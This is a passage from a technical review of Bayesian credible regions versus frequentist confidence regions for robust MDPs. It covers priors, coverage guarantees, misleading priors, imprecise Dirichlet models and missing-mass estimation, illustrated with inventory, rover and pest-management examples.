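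Suppose the learner has good prior information, worth 50 imaginary transitions split (15, 10, 25). Adding the ten real transitions brings the counts to (18, 12, 30), which reduces the radius to 0.24 and raises the worst-case value to 0.38. A learner using only the data would need about 150 transitions to guarantee the same value. The table gives the worst-case value of acting for several prior strengths, with the radius in brackets, assuming the observed frequencies stay at (0.3, 0.2, 0.5).

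| Real transitions | Data only | Uniform prior, worth 3 | Informed prior, worth 50 | Informed prior, worth 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (no limit) | 0 (0.97) | 0.37 (0.26) | 0.46 (0.08) |
| 10 | 0.03 (0.94) | 0.21 (0.51) | 0.38 (0.24) | 0.46 (0.08) |
| 100 | 0.35 (0.30) | 0.40 (0.18) | 0.42 (0.15) | 0.46 (0.08) |
| 1,000 | 0.45 (0.09) | 0.47 (0.06) | 0.47 (0.06) | 0.48 (0.05) |

A prior matters while its imaginary counts are large compared with the real ones. After 1,000 real transitions, it hardly matters whether the learner started with 3 imaginary transitions or 50. With 500 imaginary transitions, the learner starts out confident, and the first hundred real transitions barely change its estimates. This confidence helps here only because both informed priors have the right proportions.

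A uniform prior also does little to reduce the amount of data a large state space requires. With 20 equally likely next states, two actions and 95% confidence, a credible region with a radius of 0.1 requires roughly 2,800 transitions per state-action pair, compared with 4,100 for the Hoeffding set. Once the observed counts outweigh the prior, the posterior is about as wide as the sampling error, so the limit that Qian and colleagues found for frequentist sets applies here too.

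Russel and Petrik draw 1,000 posterior samples for each state and action and assume that the sampling error is negligible. But with 20 states, two actions and 95% confidence, each radius has to be the 99.875% quantile, which is the 999th of the 1,000 sorted distances. Only one sample lies beyond it, so the radius depends heavily on a couple of extreme draws. An inventory problem with 30 states and 30 actions would need about 18,000 samples per state-action pair to have even one beyond the required quantile.

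### When one state's data narrow the others

A more basic limitation of using a separate Dirichlet prior for each state and action is that a thousand transitions from one state don't improve the learner's estimates for any other state, so every state-action pair needs its own data. In many environments, though, the same few unknown quantities govern the transitions from every state.

Suppose the shopkeeper's daily demand has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 unit and an unknown mean. Every transition probability then depends on that one mean. Even with a flat prior over the mean, after n days the learner knows it to within about 1.96/√n at 95% confidence. The L1 distance between two such demand distributions is about 0.8d when their means differ by d, so it takes about 245 days of sales to reach a radius of 0.1 for every state and action at once. The standard frequentist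 set needs 164,000 transitions to reach that radius in an environment with 20 states and two actions.

This saving comes from assuming that demand is normal, has a known spread and is the same in every state. The prior over the mean contributes almost nothing to it. A parametric prior of this kind restricts the posterior to a small subset of the possible environments, whereas a Dirichlet prior spreads it over all of them.

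Often the states are similar but not identical. A hierarchical prior gives each state its own parameter and assumes that these parameters vary around an unknown common mean. Suppose daily demand has a standard deviation of 1, as before, and mean demand varies between states with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the common mean has been estimated precisely from other states' data, the best estimate for a state with n observations gives a weight of n/(n + 25) to its own average and 25/(n + 25) to the common mean. This is equivalent to adding 25 imaginary observations whose average is the common mean. The more the states differ, the fewer imaginary observations the common mean counts for. The learner can estimate that variation too.

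Behzadian and colleagues consider hierarchical models more practical than independent Dirichlet priors because they can generalise between states even when the log has far fewer transitions than the environment has states. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) uses the same structure to learn the rewards of many actions. Evidence from every action updates a small set of shared parameters, and each action's own parameters describe how it deviates from them. The term "hierarchical" can mislead, because *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (2025) applies it to a model with a Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair, which alone doesn't pool any data.

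*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) shows that shared structure can shrink a plausible set without any prior distribution. In one example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable channels. The probability of successful communication at each position is a weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities, where the weights are known but the reliabilities are not. Suppose the data put the first reliability between 0.7 and 0.8 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. At a position where each channel has weight 0.5, the probability must lie between 0.55 and 0.70, even if the rover has never been there.

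Schnitzer and colleagues tested this with 100,000 simulated trajectories per problem and 99.9% confidence. Their baseline already pooled the counts of transitions known to have identical probabilities, a technique called parameter tying, which *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) also uses. On the smallest rover problem, the baseline put the best policy's probability of success between 0 and 0.80, and the shared parameters narrowed this range to 0.49–0.52. The range shrank from 0.67–0.81 to 0.72–0.77 on an aircraft problem, and from 17.5–263 to 56.5–65.5 on the largest version of a betting game. When the learner also chose which data to collect, it needed up to ten times fewer trajectories to reach a given guarantee.

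The coupling between states makes the exact plausible set non-rectangular, so Schnitzer and colleagues plan with larger rectangular sets that keep most of the gain. Their method can also reveal that the assumed structure is wrong. The plausible set is empty if no parameters fit all the intervals at once, and this happens with probability at most δ when the structure is correct.

The strongest structural assumption is that the true environment is one of a few fully specified candidates. The first ten transitions of the running example favoured a probability of 0.5 for s3 over 0.3 by only 2.4 to 1. If half of the first hundred transitions go to s3, the ratio rises to about 6,100 to 1. A learner that started with only these two candidates, equally likely, would then be almost certain that the probability is 0.5, while one with a uniform Dirichlet prior would still have a radius of 0.18.

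Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, use a finite list of threat types from prior intelligence to plan an unmanned aircraft's survey of locations that may hold hostile radar. Each type has its own probabilities for what the aircraft will observe and whether it will be exposed. The planner first guards against every type on the list at each location, then drops those that the posterior makes implausible. In simulations, it collected higher rewards and suffered fewer exposures than both a nominal planner and a robust planner whose list never changed. Its guarantee holds only while the true type remains on the list.

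### How much priors helped in experiments

Russel and Petrik compared credible regions with data-only sets in four experiments. In each, they fixed a true environment, simulated datasets from it, built a plausible set from each dataset and computed a safe return estimate, usually at 95% confidence. They scored each method by its average error, where error is the absolute difference between this estimate and the return of the best policy in the true environment. A low error means a tight guarantee, but doesn't show that the chosen policy earns more. A violation is an estimate above the chosen policy's true return.

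The comparison included the Hoeffding set, its monotone-value version and a planner that treats the posterior mean as the true model. For the Hoeffding set, Russel and Petrik assumed that any transition missing from the dataset was impossible. This gave the set an advantage by making it smaller, but its formal guarantee doesn't cover this assumption.

Two of the experiments involved a single update, in which one action leads to five next states with known values of 1 to 5. The first used a uniform Dirichlet prior and 200 datasets at each size, from 20 to 100 transitions. Credible regions had a lower error than both Hoeffding sets. In a rough calculation where all five next states are equally frequent in the data, the action is worth 3 in the nominal model. After 20 transitions, the credible region guarantees about 2.0 and the Hoeffding set about 1.6; after 100, the figures are about 2.5 and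 2.3. Both kinds of set had a violation rate of 0%, although the experiment allowed 5%. The posterior mean had the lowest error but offered no meaningful safety.

The second single-update test used an inventory prior. The shop starts with five units and orders nothing. Demand is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and the prior on that mean is a normal distribution centred on 3. Credible regions now did significantly better than the Hoeffding sets, with almost the same violation rates as before.

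In both tests, however, Russel and Petrik drew the true environment from the same prior that they gave the learner. This favours the Bayesian methods because the prior is guaranteed to be correct, whereas a shopkeeper who expects demand of about 3 could be wrong.

The third experiment used the RiverSwim benchmark, in which a swimmer moves along a chain of states and often fails to move against the current. It ran 100 times, with 20 to 100 transitions from each state and a uniform Dirichlet prior over all states. Credible regions were only slightly better than the Hoeffding sets, and no robust method had any violations.

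Russel and Petrik attribute the small improvement to the uninformative prior. The prior may even have done some harm in this problem. Swimming with the current always leads to the same next state, but in the usual six-state version, a uniform prior adds one imaginary transition to each of the other five. After 20 real transitions, the posterior mean still gives those five states a combined probability of 5/26, or 19%. The Hoeffding set avoided this problem because it treated transitions missing from the data as impossible.

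The fourth experiment concerned a growing pest population that a land manager can treat at a cost. Each year's population is the previous year's multiplied by a growth rate, up to the limit the land can support, and treatment lowers the growth rate by an amount that depends on the population. The manager sees only a noisy count, grouped into 20 states. The prior was this growth model with normally distributed uncertainty, so data from one population level informed the rest. Credible regions gave tighter guarantees than the Hoeffding sets, again with no violations. (The confidence level is 90% in the plot but 95% in the text.) *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), an earlier version of the work, claims only that credible regions improve "somewhat" on the conservative data-only methods.

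Credible regions also appear larger than necessary, given their violation rates of 0%. Russel and Petrik's method, RSVF, which fits the set to the value function without requiring that the set contain the true environment, had lower errors in all four experiments. In the first single-update test, its violation rate was 5%, the maximum permitted.

### Later tests and learned priors

The follow-up by Behzadian and colleagues reports results for both kinds of set on five problems. The table covers ordinary L1 sets at 95% confidence. It shows how far the guaranteed return falls below the best return in the nominal model, as a fraction of that best return. A value above 1 means the guaranteed return is negative.

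| Problem | Credible region | Confidence region |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 5.83 |
| Pest population | 5.24 | 5.66 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Credible regions did better than frequentist ones on every task, but by a wide margin only on machine replacement. The RiverSwim prior was uniform over reachable states, so it put no imaginary counts on impossible transitions, and the guarantee was noticeably better than the frequentist one. Cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, had 200 states and a uniform Dirichlet prior. If this prior covers all 200 next states, it adds 200 imaginary transitions to each state-action pair, which makes it far from weak even though it is uniform.

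Even with a credible region, the guarantees for the inventory and population problems are close to zero or negative, so a prior alone did not make these sets useful. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the problem gets worse as the number of states grows, because the radius of a credible region increases relative to what a guarantee on the return requires.

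Recent work also tries to get an informative prior without asking an expert, for example by learning it from related environments, much as a chain of shops could use sales at its existing branches to predict demand at a new one. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) describes recent deep-learning methods that do this by choosing the prior that makes the data from a collection of MDPs most probable. When the model is a neural network, these methods can't compute that probability exactly, and such difficulties often prevent them from learning representations that distinguish tasks. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead specifies a prior over the parameters of an environment model and updates it with a fixed log. It then looks for the policy with the best return averaged over the posterior, so it doesn't need to decide which environments are plausible enough to guard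 against.

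## What does "95 percent" promise, and what if the prior is wrong?

At the same nominal confidence, credible regions have mostly been smaller than confidence regions, but the two percentages measure different things. A 95% credible region holds 95% of the posterior probability, yet it can still exclude the true environment in most datasets.

### Two guarantees

Suppose the learner has built a plausible set from a dataset D. For each policy π, let L(π) be its worst return over the set and R(π) its return in the true environment P*. Russel and Petrik prove a guarantee for each kind of set:

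Confidence region: Pr( L(π) ≤ R(π) for every π | P* ) ≥ 1 − δ

Credible region: Pr( L(π) ≤ R(π) for every π | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

The vertical bar means "given", and the two lines differ only in what follows it.

| | Confidence region | Credible region |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The true environment | The dataset |
| What varies | The dataset | The environment, according to the posterior |
| What the guarantee needs | Independent transitions | Independent transitions and a prior |
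| What makes it fail | An unlucky dataset | A true environment with low posterior probability |

*Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (Ma, Chen and Chen, 2025) defines the same pair for any unknown distribution. Its posterior guarantee applies only within a chosen family of distributions, because a posterior gives no probability to anything outside the family its prior covers.

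The frequentist guarantee is most valuable when nobody can justify a prior. Suppose a firm runs the same learner in 1,000 warehouses. With 95% confidence regions, it can expect at most 50 of the guarantees to fail, no matter how the warehouses differ, even if an adversary chose them. With 95% credible regions, it can expect the same only if the warehouses vary in the way the prior describes.

But the frequentist guarantee is about all the logs the shopkeeper might have had, and she has only one. A procedure that ignores the data and returns every possible environment 95% of the time, and an empty set otherwise, gives a valid 95% confidence region, yet anyone who gets the empty set knows it is wrong. This can happen with serious methods too. The set that Schnitzer and colleagues construct is occasionally empty even when their assumptions hold. The Bayesian guarantee is about the log she has.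 Given these transitions and this prior, the policy will earn at least the stated amount with 95% probability, which is what a learner with a single log wants to know.

The numbers can be close even though the guarantees differ. Suppose five of ten transitions lead to s3. Under a uniform prior over the probabilities of the three next states, the posterior probability is 90% that the chance of moving to s3 is at least 0.29. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit at 90% confidence is 0.27.

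### Right on average over the prior

Credible regions do have a frequentist property, though a weaker one. If we draw an environment from the prior and then a dataset from that environment, a 95% credible region contains the environment with probability 95%. This is because the region holds 95% of the posterior for every dataset, so its coverage, the rate at which it contains the true environment, is 95% when averaged over datasets. Averaging over environments gives the same number. Coverage is therefore correct on average over the prior, but it can be higher in some environments and much lower in others.

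The extreme case occurs before the learner has seen any transitions. The earlier learner gives environment A a probability of 95% and environment B 5%, so the set containing only A is already a 95% credible region. This set contains the true environment every time if A is true and never if B is true, which averages to 95% when weighted by the prior.

Data reduce this problem but don't remove it. The next table shows how often the two 90% lower limits are safe, meaning no higher than the true probability of s3, over all possible datasets of ten transitions.

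| True probability of s3 | Bayesian limit is safe | Clopper–Pearson limit is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 0.04 | 66.5% | 94.2% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 95.1% |

The Bayesian column averages exactly 90% over the prior, because rates of up to 100% at high probabilities make up for the failures near zero. The Bayesian limit always fails in the last row because, even if none of the ten transitions reaches s3, the limit is 0.0087, which is still above the true probability. The Clopper–Pearson column never falls below 90%, whatever the true probability.

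### When the two agree

With enough data the difference usually disappears, under conditions set out in the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. In words, the posterior comes to look like a bell curve that is centred on the observed frequencies and exactly as wide as the sampling error, whatever the prior was. In symbols, take one state-action pair with n transitions, observed frequencies p̂ and true probabilities p*. Then

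‖ Law( √n (p − p̂) | D ) − N(0, Σ) ‖ → 0, with Σ = diag(p*) − p* p*ᵀ

Here Law( · | D ) is the posterior distribution, and N(0, Σ) is the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The double bars stand for total variation, which is half the L1 distance. The convergence is in probability as n grows. For a single next state with probability p, the formula gives a posterior standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the usual standard error.

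The reasoning behind the theorem starts with the logarithm of the posterior, which is the log-likelihood plus the logarithm of the prior. The log-likelihood grows in proportion to n, while the prior term stays the same. Near its peak, the log-likelihood is close to a parabola whose width shrinks like 1/√n, and a smooth prior is almost flat over such a short distance. From one dataset to the next, p̂ varies around p* with the same spread. The gap between p̂ and p* therefore has the same distribution whether one fixes the environment and varies the data or fixes the data and varies the environment.

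This requires a fixed number of next states, each with positive probability, transitions that are independent draws, and a prior whose density is continuous and positive near the truth. Boucheron and Gassiat (2008), in *A Bernstein-Von Mises Theorem for discrete probability distributions*, note that such theorems motivate using credible and confidence regions interchangeably. However, the credible regions agree with sharp confidence regions, not with the looser Hoeffding set.

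*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* applies the theorem to transition probabilities, assuming that the data include every state and action infinitely often in the limit and that the prior becomes negligible. In a fixed log, some actions may have only three records, and for those the prior isn't negligible.

### Where the agreement breaks down

The bell curve approximation needs the expected number of arrivals, n times p, to be large, because a bell curve centred near zero would give probability to negative numbers. In the third row of the table above, the expected number is 0.4.

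The requirement gets harder to meet as the number of next states grows. Boucheron and Gassiat let the number of outcomes k increase with the sample size n and prove that the theorem still holds if k³ is at most n times the smallest outcome probability and some milder conditions are met. With 20 next states, that would mean 160,000 transitions from a single state-action pair if the states are equally likely, and 8 million if the rarest has a probability of 0.001. This is a sufficient condition in a limit theorem, so agreement may well come sooner. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein von Mises Theorem* (2023) gives a sharper bound for the same model.

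With more states than data, even a uniform prior can be badly misleading. Suppose there are 200 states, and an action always leads to the same one. The learner tries the action 100 times and sees that outcome every time. The uniform prior acts like 200 imaginary transitions, one to each state, so the posterior mean for the true next state is only 101/300, or 0.34. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.28 to 0.39, far below the true probability of 1. The learner would need to see the same outcome about 3,800 times before the posterior mean reached 0.95.

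If the next state can take infinitely many values, the posterior may never converge on the true distribution. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, for any prior, the posterior converges on the truth unless the truth lies in a set to which the prior gives probability zero. That set is usually harmless in a model with a few parameters, but it can be enormous in a model with infinitely many. David Freedman showed in 1963 that posteriors can fail to converge even for independent draws from a countable list of outcomes, and in 1965 that the pairs of truth and prior for which they do converge form a "meagre" set, which means a negligible one in topology. Persi Diaconis and Freedman later found such failures in a practical problem, estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape.

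Many statisticians concluded that Bayesian methods were unfit for frequentist use in such models. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, argues that the examples show only that a condition on the prior is missing. Lorraine Schwartz had already given such a condition in 1965. It requires the prior to put positive weight on every neighbourhood of the truth, as measured by KL divergence.

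But convergence alone doesn't make the 95% correct. In 1999, Freedman gave an example in which ball-shaped credible sets have the wrong coverage even in the limit. *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2014) attributes this to the squared distance between the truth and the posterior mean, whose variance scales differently in the Bayesian and frequentist calculations. The shape of the set is part of the problem, since *Adaptive Bernstein-von Mises theorems in Gaussian white noise* (2014) obtains correct coverage in the limit with credible regions of a different geometry.

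*Frequentist properties of Bayesian inequality tests* (2016) gives a more general explanation. In finitely many dimensions, a smooth prior looks like ordinary volume at small scales, so it favours no direction there, but infinite-dimensional spaces have no equivalent of ordinary volume. The paper lists cumulative probabilities as an exception for which the theorem still holds. With a suitable prior, a shopkeeper who knows nothing about the shape of demand can therefore still trust a credible interval for the chance that demand exceeds ten units.

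### A misleading prior

A credible region can fail even without any of these difficulties. Suppose an action reaches s3 with probability 0.3, but the learner's prior is equivalent to 50 imaginary transitions, 40 of them to s3. The prior mean is then 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. After 450 real transitions, 135 of them to s3, the posterior mean is (40 + 135)/500, or 0.35. The estimate is still 0.05 too high, even though nine-tenths of the evidence is now real.

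The table covers the case where 30% of the real transitions reach s3. The last column is the share of all possible datasets for which the credible interval contains 0.3.

| Real transitions | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.45–0.65 | 0% |
| 450 | 0.35 | 0.31–0.39 | 32% |
| 3,000 | 0.31 | 0.29–0.32 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.29–0.31 | 92% |

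After 450 transitions, the posterior assigns less than 1% probability to values of 0.3 or below. If s3 is worth 1 and the other states 0, the supposedly safe estimate is 0.31 and the true value is 0.30. This error is small, but over a long horizon even a bias of 0.05 in one probability can grow into a large error in value.

This pattern fits a rule in *Accuracy of Gaussian approximation in nonparametric Bernstein–von Mises Theorem* (2019) that credible sets become unreliable when the squared bias of the estimate exceeds its variance. Here, the squared bias exceeds the variance until about 3,000 real transitions.

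The posterior also gives no sign that the prior and the data conflict. Under this prior, the chance of 15 or fewer arrivals in the first 50 transitions is below one in a million, yet the resulting interval is no wider than if the prior and the data had both pointed to 0.55. Its width depends almost entirely on the total number of real and imaginary transitions.

An equally confident prior helps if it is right. If the 50 imaginary transitions had put the probability at its true value of 0.3, the 95% interval after 50 real transitions would have contained that value in more than 99% of datasets.

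### Letting the data judge the prior

The learner can allow for its prior being wrong. With the simplest hierarchical prior, it gives a probability of one half to the informed prior and one half to a uniform one. The first 50 transitions then favour the uniform prior by about 160,000 to 1, because 15 arrivals at s3 would be so improbable under the informed prior. The posterior mean is 0.31 and the 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.44. Even ten transitions, three of them to s3, favour the uniform prior by more than 40 to 1.

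With this safeguard, the learner keeps most of the informed prior's advantage when that prior is right. If the true probability were 0.8 and 40 of the 50 transitions reached s3, the data would favour the informed prior by five to one. The safeguard works less well when the prior is only slightly wrong. If the true probability were 0.7, we would expect 35 arrivals, and the data would still favour the informed prior by two to one.

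Hierarchical priors over many states rely on the same mechanism, since the learner uses the data from all the states to estimate how much weight to give the common mean. They require further assumptions, because the states must resemble one another in the way the model specifies and the learner has to choose a prior for how much they differ. In a problem with only a few states, the data provide little information about the size of those differences.

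### Using many priors at once

Robust Bayesian analysis starts from a class of priors instead of a single one. It updates each prior with the same data and reports the full range of answers. The wider that range, the more the answer depends on the choice of prior.

Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model applies this to categories. Walley's example of a bag of coloured marbles, which Bernard (2006) repeats in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, shows the motivation. Six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With a uniform prior over "red" and "not red", the probability that the next marble is red is 2/8, or 0.25. With a uniform prior over red, blue and green, it is 2/9, or 0.22. The answer depends on how one groups the colours, although the grouping gives no information about red. The running example has the same problem. Its estimate for s3 is 0.46 with three next states, but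 would be 0.5 if s1 and s2 counted as one.

Walley's model fixes the total number of imaginary observations, s, and allows every way of dividing them between the categories. As Hutter (2009), in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, sets out, the expected probability of category i then ranges over

[ nᵢ/(n + s), (nᵢ + s)/(n + s) ]

where nᵢ is its count and n the total. Walley recommends a value of s between 1 and 2. With s = 2, the probability of red is between 0.125 and 0.375 under any grouping. For five arrivals at s3 in ten transitions, the interval runs from 0.417 to 0.583.

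This interval is a range of estimates, one for each prior. It isn't a confidence interval, because it doesn't include sampling error. If the true probability is 0.5, the interval contains it in 66% of datasets with 10 transitions but only 8% of those with 1,000. Coverage gets worse with more data because the interval's width, s/(n + s), shrinks faster than sampling error does.

Hutter treats the combination with credible intervals as a separate step. One way is to compute a credible interval under every prior in the class and take the lowest and highest ends. For five in ten at 90%, this gives 0.20 to 0.80 with s = 2. With s = 1 it gives 0.22 to 0.78, which is exactly the Clopper–Pearson interval. For a single probability, then, full protection against the choice of prior removes all the narrowing that the prior had provided.

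The imprecise Dirichlet model has other limits. If there is any chance of misrecording an observation, its predictions remain completely uninformative no matter how much data arrives. It also learns too fast from zero counts when s = 2, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which studies systems where one fault can disable several components.

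That work also considers classes of informative priors, with ranges for both the expected probability and the strength s. The resulting estimates do reflect a conflict between prior and data. Suppose the learner's priors put the probability of s3 between 0.7 and 0.9, with a strength of 10 to 50 imaginary transitions. If 40 of 50 real transitions reach s3, the posterior means run from 0.75 to 0.85. If only 15 do, they run from 0.37 to 0.60. This range is more than twice as wide, and a single Dirichlet prior would not have produced that widening. But the range still excludes the observed frequency of 0.3, so it is better for detecting a conflict than for guaranteeing that the true probability lies inside it.

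### Worst cases around the posterior

Another approach keeps one prior but allows for error in the posterior. It comes from distributionally robust optimisation, the study of decisions that guard against the worst distribution in a set. Most of this work concerns a single decision, such as how much stock to order, so it doesn't deal with errors that build up over a long horizon.

*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) draws a set around each candidate distribution, finds the worst case in each set and averages these worst cases over the posterior. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, object that this average doesn't correspond to any single worst-case distribution. They instead build one set from the whole posterior, in one of two ways. The first set contains every distribution within a chosen KL divergence of the posterior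 predictive, the average of the candidates weighted by their posterior probabilities. The second contains every distribution whose average KL divergence from the candidates is within a chosen limit.

Dellaporta and colleagues warn that a small sample and an over-concentrated prior lead to overly optimistic decisions. Their sets protect against this only if the radius is large enough, and the radius required depends on the true distribution. In the misleading-prior example, the first version needs a radius of 0.127 after 50 real transitions and 0.0056 after 450. The larger radius gives a wide set, which after 50 transitions includes every probability of s3 from 0.30 to 0.79. The learner can't calculate either radius without knowing that the true probability of s3 is 0.3, so Dellaporta and colleagues suggest estimating the required radius from the data.

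They tested the method on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller chooses stock before knowing demand, using 500 datasets of 20 past observations each. With five products and normally distributed demand, both new sets gave a better trade-off between the mean and variance of the cost than the earlier Bayesian method. On a portfolio of 28 stocks, the version based on average divergence performed about as well as the earlier method but took a hundredth of a second to solve instead of several seconds.

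A wrong model is harder to deal with than a wrong prior. If the learner assumes demand is normal when it isn't, more data make the posterior settle on the normal distribution closest to the truth, and the credible region shrinks around that distribution. A follow-up paper, *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025), shows the effect on the earlier sets with an example where outliers make up 20% of the data. The true distribution has a divergence of 0.38 from the posterior predictive, while a wrong distribution with too high a mean has a divergence of only 0.18. Any set large enough to contain the true distribution therefore also contains the wrong one.

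Their remedy changes both the posterior and the distance. The new posterior doesn't assume the model is correct, and the new distance, called maximum mean discrepancy, compares averages of many smooth functions under the two distributions. The truth, at 0.55, is then closer than the wrong distribution, at 0.65. When the model is correct, the new set covers a slightly larger area than the old ones.

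Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, separate the two problems. For small sets with a common type of divergence, they show that the worst-case cost is approximately

expected cost + a · SD(average cost across environments) + b · average SD(cost within an environment)

where SD is the standard deviation and a and b grow with the sizes of the two sets, one around the posterior and one around the model of chance within each environment. In the running example with a uniform prior, the first standard deviation falls from 0.13 after ten transitions to 0.016 after a thousand. The second stays near 0.5. More data therefore reduce the harm from a slightly wrong posterior, but not the harm from a slightly wrong model.

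It also matters whether the set surrounds the prior or the posterior, and two papers on investing with an unknown average return differ on this. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) places a single set around the prior. Ordinary Bayesian learning can then continue under each prior in the set, and the result is less pessimistic than if an opponent could choose a new distribution at every moment. *Robust Bayesian Portfolio Optimization with Discrepancy-based Posterior Ambiguity* (2026) places the set around the posterior estimate, so it moves as data arrive. This makes the investor time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan that is best today may no longer be best tomorrow by the investor's own criterion. The paper reformulates the problem to remove this inconsistency.

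### Checking coverage by simulation

Simulation can measure coverage directly. An analyst fixes an environment, generates several hundred datasets from it, builds a plausible set from each and counts how many sets contain the true environment. Russel and Petrik's violation rates check coverage in this way, but the check is mild in the single-update tests because the true environment was drawn from the prior. A more demanding test would use environments that the prior makes unlikely, such as one with a true probability of 0.3 when the prior mean is 0.8.

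Even if 200 simulated datasets produce no failures, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in that environment is below about 1.5%. An environment with 20 states and two actions has 760 free transition probabilities, so simulations can cover only a tiny part of the possible environments. Each dataset also requires solving another robust MDP.

If coverage is too low, the learner can enlarge the region. Kleijn proves that in very general models, suitably enlarged credible sets become valid confidence sets as data accumulate, provided the prior meets a certain condition. The theorem applies in the limit of infinite data, and the enlargement needed for a finite log depends on the true environment. In the misleading-prior example after 450 real transitions, the interval would have to be about twice as wide to reach 95% coverage if the true probability is 0.3, and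 nearly three times as wide if it is 0.1.

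## What is plausible where the data are silent?

Suppose a learner has tried an action 100 times and a particular disaster has never followed. Without a prior, the 95% upper limit on the disaster's probability is 2.95%. This is the probability p at which 100 clean trials in a row would happen only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05. A Bayesian learner needs a prior over p, usually a Beta distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet. In Beta(a, b), a and b act like counts of imaginary disasters and imaginary clean trials. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the 95% limit is 2.92%, almost the same as without a prior.

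But other priors give very different answers. Suppose the environment has 100 states and the disaster is one of them. A uniform Dirichlet prior over the 100 next states gives the probability of disaster a Beta(1, 99) prior. A learner that expects each action to have only a few possible outcomes might instead spread a single imaginary transition evenly over the 100 states, which gives a Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior. In the table, the action earns −100 if the disaster occurs and 1 otherwise, and doing nothing earns 0.

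| Starting point | 95% upper limit on the disaster | Worst-case value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 2.95% | −1.98 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 2.92% | −1.95 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1.49% | −0.51 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.003% | 0.997 |

A robust planner refuses the action in the first three cases and takes it in the fourth. Yet Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.01, 0.99) both put the expected probability of the disaster at 1% before any data. The second prior assigns a 91% chance that p is below one in 10,000 and a 2% chance that it is above 10%. A hundred trials without a disaster nearly rule out the high values but are consistent with the tiny ones.

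100 clean trials can't show which prior is right, because they are only 1% less likely when p is one in 10,000 than when it is zero. Whether the learner guards against the disaster therefore depends only on the prior. If p is really one in 1,000, about 90% of logs this size contain no disaster, and in all of them the fourth limit is too low. A learner without a prior would need about 300 clean trials to accept the action, and 30,000 to lower its limit to one in 10,000.

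### Estimating the probability of unseen outcomes

The log contains some information about what it lacks. The missing mass is the total probability of all outcomes absent from a sample. The Good–Turing estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of the sample made up of outcomes that appear exactly once. If 100 transitions include four next states that appear once each, the estimate is 4%. If we set aside each transition in turn, its next state is absent from the other 99 in four cases, so a new transition should lead somewhere new about 4% of the time. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) restates the result that the estimate is very close to the missing mass on average.

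An estimate of the probability of unseen outcomes can be right on average but not much help with a single rare disaster, because it can be wrong in every log. Suppose the disaster has a probability of one in 10,000 and every other outcome is common. In 99% of logs with 100 transitions, the disaster is absent and the estimate is zero, when it should be one in 10,000. In the other 1%, the disaster appears once and the estimate is 1%, although every outcome has now been seen.

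*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimator at about 0.61/n. With 100 transitions, its typical error in the worst case is about 8 percentage points, and no estimator can guarantee a typical error below about 5. Relative error is harder to control. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without restrictions on the distribution, no estimator's relative error is sure to approach zero as the sample grows. It also warns that giving unseen outcomes a probability of zero may be a bad idea.

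Taleghan, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), in *PAC Optimal MDP Planning with Application to Invasive Species Management*, use Good–Turing to tighten a plausible set. They study how to control tamarisk, a plant that crowds out native vegetation along rivers in the western United States. In their simulator, seeds can travel between any two stretches of river, though they rarely travel far upstream. They combine the usual L1 set with a confidence interval for the missing mass, so the set still allows unseen transitions but limits their total probability. Together with better rules for choosing what to simulate, this cut simulator calls by 8% to 47%.

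Inspired by that work, Russel and Petrik applied a cruder shortcut to the Hoeffding set, treating transitions missing from the data as impossible. This is a strong assumption for a set they call distribution-free. With 20 transitions per state, the fewest in their tests, a next state with a true probability of 5% has a 36% chance of being missing from the data, in which case the set certainly excludes the true environment. The method drops the assumption once the transition appears in the data, so it can treat a disaster as impossible until one has happened.

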